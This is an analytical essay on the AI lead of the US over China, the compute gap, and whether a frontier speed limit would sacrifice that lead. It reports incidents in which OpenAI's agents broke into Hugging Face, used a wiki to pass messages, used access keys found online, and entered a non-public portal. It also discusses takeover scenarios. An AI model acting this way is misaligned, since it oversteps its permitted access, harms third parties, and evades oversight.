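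*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by comparing the day a model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

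An average over several months depends less on the date chosen. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The follower will take equally long to reach the leader's current level only if it improves as fast as the leader did. A follower with fewer chips may take longer.

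The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests to estimate a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

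A model six months behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. One likely reason is that some developers train on the public questions, on purpose or by accident. They may also work hardest on the abilities that well-known tests measure. So a three-month gap on a popular index probably understates how far behind the followers are.

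### The United States and China

Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the same figures give a rough idea of how far China trails. They slightly overstate the gap, since a company can use its model before publishing the weights. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 that day on another of its indexes. Opus 5.5 had 58, and Fable 5.1, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, so on that index alone Moonshot would have ranked second among the world's AI companies.

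Recent estimates of America's AI lead over China range from a few months to a year. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says "several months or more". In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert thought the model had cut the performance gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

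Much of the disagreement is about which abilities to count. In a race to automate AI research, skill at AI research matters most, and none of these indexes measures it directly. Three months is a fair estimate of the lead in general ability, but the cybersecurity results and the secret benchmarks suggest the lead is longer on hard, unfamiliar work.

### What companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lead is the gap between public releases plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July, the public gap is three months but the real lead is five.

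Leading companies hold models back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Followers have less reason to wait, because a model that is already behind loses value quickly. Chinese companies may also spend less time on safety tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety results by 2025. The real lead is therefore probably longer than it looks from public releases. But Chinese companies have secrets too, and Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best models closed.

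Outsiders don't know how long each company waits before releasing a model, so they can't measure how much longer one waits than another. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a company can use a model to develop its successor long before selling that model. Internal models, which the public cannot compare, determine who is ahead in recursive self-improvement.

### The lead in chips

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in models. The size of this lead matters to people who think the drawbacks of a speed limit would be tolerable, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on it heavily. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim, then at the RAND research institute, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more chips. Chinese models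 did not catch up that soon, but nobody disputes that the United States has kept far more chips.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| Bogaart and colleagues | Compute delivered since 2022 | about 7 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | Compute capacity, late 2026 | about 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI compute, late 2026 | about 9 to 1 |
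| Heim | Compute capacity, early 2025 | about 10 to 1 |

Part of the difference comes from chips located in one country but used by companies from another. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because American export law covers chip sales but not remote access. If Chinese companies rented another 5% of the world's compute abroad, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from about 7 to just under 5. Counting American companies' data centres abroad would raise it again.

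China's own factories cannot make up the difference soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under very generous assumptions about its production. China's position therefore depends heavily on American chips that its companies buy, smuggle or rent.

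The United States' 7-to-1 advantage over China in compute amounts to a longer lead than the few months separating their models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes a little over two years, so China would now have about as much compute as the United States had two years ago.

One explanation is that a country can build the best model without having the most chips, as long as one laboratory has enough. Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products in large numbers. American companies also use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models, and use the rest to serve customers or run experiments.

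In 2025 the AI Futures Project supposed that China would put two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's compute, into one national project. America's chips would stay divided among rival companies, and the largest American project would have 15–20% of the world's compute. America's lead in compute would then shrink from 5 to 1 between the countries to 1.5 or 2 to 1 between their largest projects, and the group expected China to trail by three to six months. If China has only 10% of the world's compute in total, as newer figures suggest, the largest American project would have two to three times as much compute as China's under the same plan.

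China hasn't concentrated its chips in this way so far. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and will probably remain far behind until at least 2028. A national project would have to link many such sites or rent chips abroad.

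Even a successful project of this kind would copy only part of the leader's advantage. One large training run can produce a competitive model, but recursive self-improvement also needs chips every day to run experiments and the AIs that do the research.

### How followers catch up

A follower also saves time by not having to discover everything for itself. The most disputed method is distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own supply of training data.

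OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too, and by May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this kind of distillation is illegal. It also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on. Anthropic gives the companies' talent and loopholes in American export controls as further reasons why their models are so close to American ones.

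The dates also suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. That is very little time to collect a model's answers, train on them and test the result, so Moonshot must have done much of the work earlier, perhaps with the help of older American models. Distillation also can't be used on a model that its developer hasn't released, so it reduces only the public part of a lead. It also requires chips, which is why Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls could weaken it.

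Followers can also use the leader's models as research tools. Anthropic says Chinese companies use American models this way, just as its own engineers do. This could become the more important route to catching up as AI does more of the research, because followers could then use the leader's best public model to carry out research, not just to get answers. If a waiting period let a company sell its new model but not use it for research, rivals could still use that model for their own research.

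Followers can learn ideas without having the models themselves. The AI Futures Project points out that anyone can learn a good deal about an AI by talking to it or reading its documentation and papers about it. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. OpenAI had shown that models do better if they reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek adopted this approach faster than many American companies. By Raschka's count, R1 came 130 days after the first closed model of the same level. A follower that knows a method works doesn't have to spend months on ideas that fail, but it still has to build and train the model.

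Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. The AI Futures Project describes companies hiring away their competitors' best people with higher salaries and then questioning them about technical secrets. It thinks that leaks of all kinds keep the big American and Chinese companies within about a year of one another. Job changes probably do more than anything else to keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Google close together, since their staff live in the same cities and can move in a week. The movement of researchers between China and the United States may even lengthen the American lead. Wang says that many Chinese researchers move to America, where they find better pay, more chips and talented colleagues.

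Stealing a model's weights could erase more of a lead at once than any other way of catching up. A thief who copies the leader's newest internal model catches up completely that day, including on the part of the lead that no benchmark shows. But the thief needs chips to keep up afterwards. Suppose it has half as many as the leader and both use the stolen model to do all their research. The thief has half as many AI researchers and runs half as many experiments, so it progresses at about half the speed. After six months it is where the leader was after three, and it needs another six months to reach the level the leader has by then. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both secrets and finished weights and still never quite closes the gap.

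Better security would make most of these routes harder, but strict measures could also slow the leader. The AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would resign if a government moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

Nobody has measured how many months each route saves China, but events in November 2026 allow an indirect estimate. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American companies moved that month to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at once, and the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the upper end at nine months. If they are right, the three routes together have been saving China between three and six months, and distillation alone less than that.

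### Have leads grown or shrunk since 2024?

How much the American lead seems to have shrunk depends on the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models and finds that the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026 it had fallen to between two and three and a half months, so measured from the peak, the lead seems to have collapsed. But by Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in the summer of 2024, slightly further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. DeepSeek also went from almost ten months behind to about four with a single release, one month after the peak. The two measures use different indexes, but a gap that can change so much in a month doesn't show a clear trend.

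The average gap has changed less. Epoch AI found a gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. Chinese and open-weight models have roughly kept pace with the leading models since early 2025, and have caught up somewhat in hacking.

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. If frontier progress is now nearly twice as fast as it was before late 2025, as METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead covers almost as much progress as a six-month lead did then. The average gap in Epoch AI's scores has risen slightly, from about 7 points in its 2025 figures (the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5) to 8 in the later ones.

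Followers have kept up despite an increasingly severe shortage of chips. This counts against the simplest argument for a growing American lead, because if chips decided everything, the lead in models should have grown along with the lead in chips. The lead in models may still grow, because Chinese companies could draw on chips they had stockpiled before the export controls tightened, and the largest American data centres have only recently come into use.

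### What would make leads longer?

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, further restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and suppress distillation. In the scenario where they succeed, the lead is still growing in 2028, and China doesn't get the abilities American models gain that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, governments leave these gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Those models might even benefit China more than better models benefit America, if China's companies and army adopt them faster.

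Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and that better models then help with the research. Followers have avoided the full effect of their chip shortage by copying, so the lead should lengthen once they can't. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, which is much longer than the nine months that Ahmed and Parekh consider possible with the same three routes targeted. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, and it published the paper two months before Kimi K3 narrowed the gap.

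Enforcement is the weakest point of export controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to bring remote access to chips under export law, but by May the Senate hadn't passed the bill. A government could also shorten the lead deliberately by allowing more chip sales. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, estimated that if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's older H200 chips, they could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money.

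Leaders could extend their lead by keeping their best models private for longer, so that followers couldn't train on the models' answers or use them to do research. The leaders would earn less from those models, and the public would know even less about how far ahead they were.

The AI Futures Project thought that if export controls were enforced only moderately well, China might make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, and America's lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict controls that also covered chipmaking equipment might preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. A long American lead is therefore more likely if the decisive progress comes soon than if it takes another decade.

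The next model releases will give an early indication of whether the lead will reach twelve months by the start of 2028. For that to happen, no Chinese company can match the best American models of January 2027 before then. If a Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5.2 in the spring of 2027, the lead would be about six months, and the November measures would not yet have had much effect.

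## Why might a speed limit cost little advantage?

American AI companies lead Chinese ones by a few months in models and by about two years in chips. If chips matter more, an American company could give up some of its lead in models and still stay ahead. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In an October analysis for Forethought, Parrack quantifies the American lead. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be safer and examines whether the United States could do so without losing its lead.

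### What a lead in chips is worth

Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, and thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both have equally capable AI. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because a laboratory that runs two experiments at once can't use the result of one to design the other.

The two numbers fit a square-root rule:

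research speed ∝ (research compute)^0.5

If speed grows with the square root of the number of chips (an exponent of 0.5), a laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as another goes 1.87 times as fast, and it would need four times as many to go twice as fast. Nobody has measured this exponent well. Gan also assumes 0.5. Greenblatt's formula uses 0.45, which would make the laboratory 1.76 times as fast if both had the same labour. An exponent of 0.3 would make it 1.5 times as fast, and 0.7 would make it 2.4 times as fast. The exponent may rise as AI takes over the research, because extra chips would then provide more researchers as well as more experiments.

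A leader that only wants to keep level doesn't need to know the exponent. With equally good AI and methods, it can match its rival by using as many chips as the rival does, which is 29% of its own. The exponent matters if the leader wants to know how much faster or slower it would be at other levels:

| Share of its research compute the leader still uses | Compute relative to the rival | Research speed relative to the rival |
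|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 23% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The 57% row corresponds to Parrack's suggestion that American research could use twice as much compute as China's. The lead would still grow in that case. The 23% row corresponds to a 15% cap at Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, which normally uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. If a Chinese rival also used 64% and had no cap, the American company would be slightly slower. A three-month lead would then last more than two and a half years, provided the rival gained nothing by copying.

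Some evidence suggests that chips drive progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* attributes much of the growth in AI's time horizon between 2019 and 2025 to growth in compute. If compute grew only as OpenAI then projected, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Such a long delay is less likely given METR's finding that growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. The paper's result is also a reason to expect a speed limit to sacrifice more advantage, because the more progress depends on chips, the more a company loses by taking them out of research.

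The United States' chips would give it an advantage even if Chinese models became as good as American ones. Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's compute. Parrack calculates that the United States could field about nine times as many as China, enough for several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If four American laboratories each used that amount, it would have about 14 times as much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to sell AI services abroad.

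Large numbers of AI workers help most with work that is easy to divide, such as checking millions of lines of code for flaws. They help less with research if Tadepalli is right that no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. So a nine-to-one advantage in workers is reassuring only while the two countries' models are close in quality.

Recent history is harder to reconcile with a speed ratio of 1.9. At that ratio, an American laboratory should gain nearly a month on its Chinese rival every month, yet the average gap has stayed at around three or four months. Either extra chips are worth less than Parrack estimates, or Chinese companies make up the difference by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a new technique helps a company with few chips catch up only if it helps that company more than its richer competitors. Copying meets that condition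 because the leader has much less to copy.

### Slowing the leader slows its imitators

If followers depend on the leader, a limit on the leader slows them too. Lifland and colleagues argue that American rules would have this effect on China even without binding it, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse models and methods to steal.

A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, so a leader under a speed limit may lose only part of its lead. Suppose the follower would advance by 1 unit a month alone, the leader advances by 1.9, and copying speeds up the follower in proportion to the gap between them. The gap settles where copying supplies the missing 0.9 units a month. Say this happens at 5.7 units, a lead of three months. If a speed limit then cuts the leader to 1.45 units a month, copying has to supply only 0.45, so the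 gap shrinks to 2.85 units and both companies advance at 1.45. At that speed, the gap is a lead of about two months. If the follower had kept advancing at 1.9, it would have overtaken the leader in just over a year.

So the leader's limit would slow its rival as much as it slowed the leader, without any treaty. The leader would stay ahead but lose a third of its lead, and if it slowed to 1 unit a month it would lose all of it. A leader that wanted to keep its lead would also have to make copying harder. If better security and action against distillation halved the rate of copying, the lead in the example would rise to almost four months despite the limit.

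Some limits do little to slow imitation. If a company may sell its new model immediately but not use it for research, followers can distil as much from it as before. A cap on research compute leaves followers fewer good models to copy, but it also frees chips for serving customers, including any who secretly collect answers for a competitor.

The other way to keep the lead is for China to slow down as well. Amodei wants democratic governments to attempt this, though he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to check. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. Promising that a shared limit will preserve the American lead therefore gives China a reason to refuse it.

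### Time to secure the laboratories

Rivals can steal a lead that a company spent months building. Parrack calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if China can remove most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and secrets, and says frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that Hacktron, a security startup with far less money and patience than a state, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

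Some security work, such as vetting staff, replacing equipment and separating networks, takes the same amount of time however fast AI advances. If AI develops more slowly, any model stolen before this work is finished will be less dangerous.

This makes up for the lost speed only if the risk of theft falls enough. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and a 50% chance of losing all of it to thieves before its security is adequate. On average, it keeps three months of its lead. If a speed limit shortens the lead to four months, the company is better off on average only if the limit also reduces the chance of theft to below 25%. If the limit just prolongs the period when the company is insecure, it makes things worse.

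Companies could also improve security without slowing down, by hiring more people and accepting some inconvenience. The argument is therefore stronger for a limit that a company can relax in exchange for good security than for one that applies regardless. It is also stronger when the lead is large, because a company only a few weeks ahead has little to protect from its closest rivals.

### Setbacks from haste

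A faster pace can also lead to accidents that delay a developer. Parrack reports that in 2026, besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a German software wiki as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a release OpenAI cancelled in September have delayed the company by weeks to months.

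Parrack compares AI development to a long race, in which a runner who sprints at the start may finish later than one who keeps a steady pace. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" for the same idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

The time saved by avoiding setbacks has to make up for the slower pace. The earlier calculation for exponential growth implies that a 14-day wait leaves a developer with 91% of its former speed, a loss of about 1.1 months a year. Avoiding one five-week pause each year would make up for that. With a 90-day wait, the loss is more than four months a year. OpenAI's bad autumn is weak evidence that setbacks of that size will happen every year, because it comes from one company's worst year.

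If Anthropic's six-week postponement sets it back only two or three days, as Lifland estimates, the pauses forced on OpenAI may also have delayed it by much less than they lasted, in which case avoiding them would save little time. OpenAI's leaders say the September pause hurt the company competitively, but in October its GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That supports the view that a short slowdown loses a developer little ground, but it weakens the view that haste wastes a lot of time.

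If the benefits of a steadier pace made up for the delay, companies would have a reason to adopt it without a law. That reason may be too weak, because some of the harm from an accident falls on others. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, and a serious attack would harm people who have no connection with AI. A slower pace could therefore be worthwhile for the country even if it delays the company.

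### Taking the compute from customers

In Gan's model, a company could do much more safety work without delaying its research. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Takeoff lasts 18 months, and a regulator may reduce the value customers get from AI services in that time by up to 11.5%, or about two months' worth.

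If the company spends this allowance evenly, safety research rises to 14.8% of compute, customers' share falls to 35.2%, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 58%. The probability drops to 51% if the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time AI is halfway through the takeoff. Customers lose less from early safety work because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage, and the results of that work reduce the danger at every later stage.

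The claim is correct in that a company that did this would lose none of its lead in research. But its AI would still improve itself as fast as ever, so the company would be getting some of the safety benefit that people hope for from a speed limit without obeying one. Gan also takes the growth of the company's computing power as given. A real company that served its customers less might earn less and later buy fewer chips.

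The conclusion can also change when the company spends most of its compute on research. In Gan's model, once research uses more than 64% of compute, customers lose less when the company takes compute from research than when it takes it from them, because each percentage point taken from research then causes a shorter delay. Anthropic's filing to sell shares implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal uses other than research, so the research share may be below 64%, but based on the company's own accounts, Gan would slow research.

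Even then, the delay can be modest. Halving research compute in the model lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1, because research speed falls by only 29% under the square-root rule and the company's supply of chips keeps growing. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months instead of 4.1. By the same equations, cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would cause a delay of about nine months, close to the year that Dean and Larsen estimate for a 15% cap. Nine months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in models.

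A research cap moves chips from research to customers, which brings in money. This is the best reason to expect no great loss of commercial advantage, the other half of Amodei's claim. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply. But if every company moved chips to customers at once, prices would fall. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI output is just above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by slightly more than 1%. With an elasticity of 1.1, raising the customers' share of compute from 19% to 51%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would increase revenue by only about 9%. Demand may respond more over several years, but it isn't safe to assume that the extra sales would pay for much of the lost research.

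### Ordinary safety rules and speed limits

Many people who fear losing the AI race to China object to AI safety rules of every kind. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated what such rules would cost. He considered laws that require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.

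He estimated that the tests would cost $25 million, about a thousandth of what he expected GPT-6's training to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them. He also treated a tenfold compute advantage as a lead of one to two years, so a 2% loss of compute would shorten the lead by three to six days.

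Alexander's estimate for those rules is convincing. Even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, America would keep nearly all its advantage. But opponents of a speed limit are right that the estimate doesn't apply to speed limits. A cap that cuts research's share of compute from 64% to 15% reduces a tenfold advantage in research compute to 2.3-fold. Alexander himself warned that lawmakers might one day want rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection.

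His comparison with export controls is still useful. He cited projections that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if the United States allowed sales of advanced chips to China. So a strict research cap would reduce relative research compute by roughly as much as the chip sales he considered a disastrous mistake. But a government can lift a cap and get the research compute back, while chips sold to China stay there.

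### Three ways the plan could fail

One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. Suppose China put two thirds of its chips, or about 7% of the world's compute, into a single research project. The largest American project, with 15–20% of the world's compute, would be faster if it used all of that for research. If it could use only 15% of its compute for research, it would have less than half of the Chinese project's research compute and, by the square-root rule, would run at about six tenths of its speed. China would erase a three-month American lead in seven to nine months.

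The government could respond by tying the limit to how much compute China uses for research instead of fixing a percentage. It could also let American companies work together, which Amodei says would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Both responses depend on finding out what China is doing. Satellites would show a huge new data centre, but they might not show that existing ones had begun to work on the same model.

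Export controls might also fail while the United States is going slowly. It would keep the chips it already has, but its lead would still shrink quickly because the total amount of compute is growing so fast. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold in a year and the United States adds only twice as much as China, a lead of 9 to 1 shrinks to about 3 to 1. The United States would lose most of its chip advantage in this case with or without a speed limit, so the limit would make matters worse only if it stayed in force after the controls had failed.

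The United States could also fall behind by accident, because it misjudged its lead or because a Chinese company made an unexpected discovery. Its extra chips would then help it catch up. An American laboratory that was three months behind but could return to 1.9 times its rival's speed would draw level in about three and a half months. It could also copy what the new leader had done, as Chinese companies do now. But it would have to notice in time that it was behind, and Chinese companies might keep their most important models secret.

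### What has to stay true

All these replies depend on progress being fairly smooth. A leader with 3.5 times as many chips as its rival has a 1.9-fold advantage in research speed when their AI is equally capable. A rival whose AI made research twice as productive would move faster despite having fewer chips. If a small lead in capability quickly grew into an advantage of that size, a company that let its rival pass could not rely on its chips to regain the lead.

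America's lead in compute must also last. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected that lead to reinforce itself. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concludes that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China more than an earlier one. A speed limit that delays the intelligence explosion by one year is therefore much safer for America's position than one that delays it by ten.

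Finally, the government or company has to be able to loosen the limit before its lead is gone. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees this as the advantage of pacing over a pause, because a country that has only slowed down can speed up again from a better position than one that has stopped. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the limits to match. Under a compute cap, companies could move chips back to research within a day of a decision, but if a legislature has to amend a law first, that may take longer than the lead lasts.

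A company acting alone could announce in advance when its limit would end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause after which training resumes if other companies don't follow. He warns that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, and that they are usually bad at this. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, proposes that safety-minded companies keep their joint lead until shortly before superintelligence and then "burn the lead" on alignment research, when they would have the most capable models to help. That would get more research out of each month of lead, but would leave almost no time to correct a mistake about how close a rival was.

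Some supporters of a limit would not want to loosen it at all. Dean and Larsen think the year their cap would gain is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want to use that year to prepare a stricter, more durable system.

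## Why might a small difference in speed decide the outcome?

If progress is fairly smooth, a leader with more chips can regain a lead it lost to a speed limit. People who expect progress to compound fear that the loss would be permanent. They argue that a lead of a few months grows into a huge gap in capability, which the leader turns into power before the follower catches up, and that nobody can then reverse the result. Leavy (2026) expressed the political version of this fear in the title of a September UnHerd column, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

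### The length of the takeoff and the length of the lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The winning project could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, 2016), whether or not the project ever uses them.

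Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. If takeoff lasts two weeks and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's model, the same rival starts three months in, and both are in takeoff for the next 15 months. *The Polarity Problem* applies the same comparison to an AI that seeks power for itself. If the AI gains power quickly compared with the lag, it will probably stop other systems from becoming as powerful.

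In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to produce one winner and a slow one to produce several contenders. But he used these terms differently from people today. His fast takeoff takes minutes to days and his slow one takes decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book. Most current forecasts fall into his "moderate" category of months or years, where he thought either result was possible.

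A speed limit that applies only to the leader lengthens its takeoff and shortens its lead. Suppose the takeoff and the lead are both six months, so the leader finishes as its rival begins. If a limit stretches the leader's takeoff to eight months, the rival will be two months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes, and four months from finishing.

### Can one project outrun the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on Hanson's blog. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could quickly outgrow everyone else. Hanson expected innovations to come from many places and spread through trade and copying, as they do in the rest of the economy, so no single project would get far ahead.

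The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a position close to Hanson's in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), another discussion in the same reading group. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Budgets have since grown, which weakens his point. A company that spends fifty times as much needs only a 200-fold gain to reach the size that team would reach with a 10,000-fold gain.

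Another participant objected that a project could steal resources instead of producing them. Christiano thought a dominant company was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even without such a jump. He accepted Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take between about four months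 and three years, so a lead of that length might be enough to win. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world in such a future.

The comparison with past wars is weaker than it looks. The German army of 1939 would have won its first battles against any army of 1910, but nobody in 1910 could have supplied it with fuel and spare parts for long.

Kokotajlo also explained how a project could pull ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Every project can use public discoveries, but the leader also has its own secret ones, so it has more ideas to work with than any single rival. Leaks and spying reduce this advantage, but he expected them to continue at human speed while research became much faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

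*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concedes that "my original argument was wrong" because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 new ones a month, mostly from public research, the rival needs three months to catch up. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a month and catches up in nine days. The leader keeps its three-month lead only if its store of secrets also grows tenfold.

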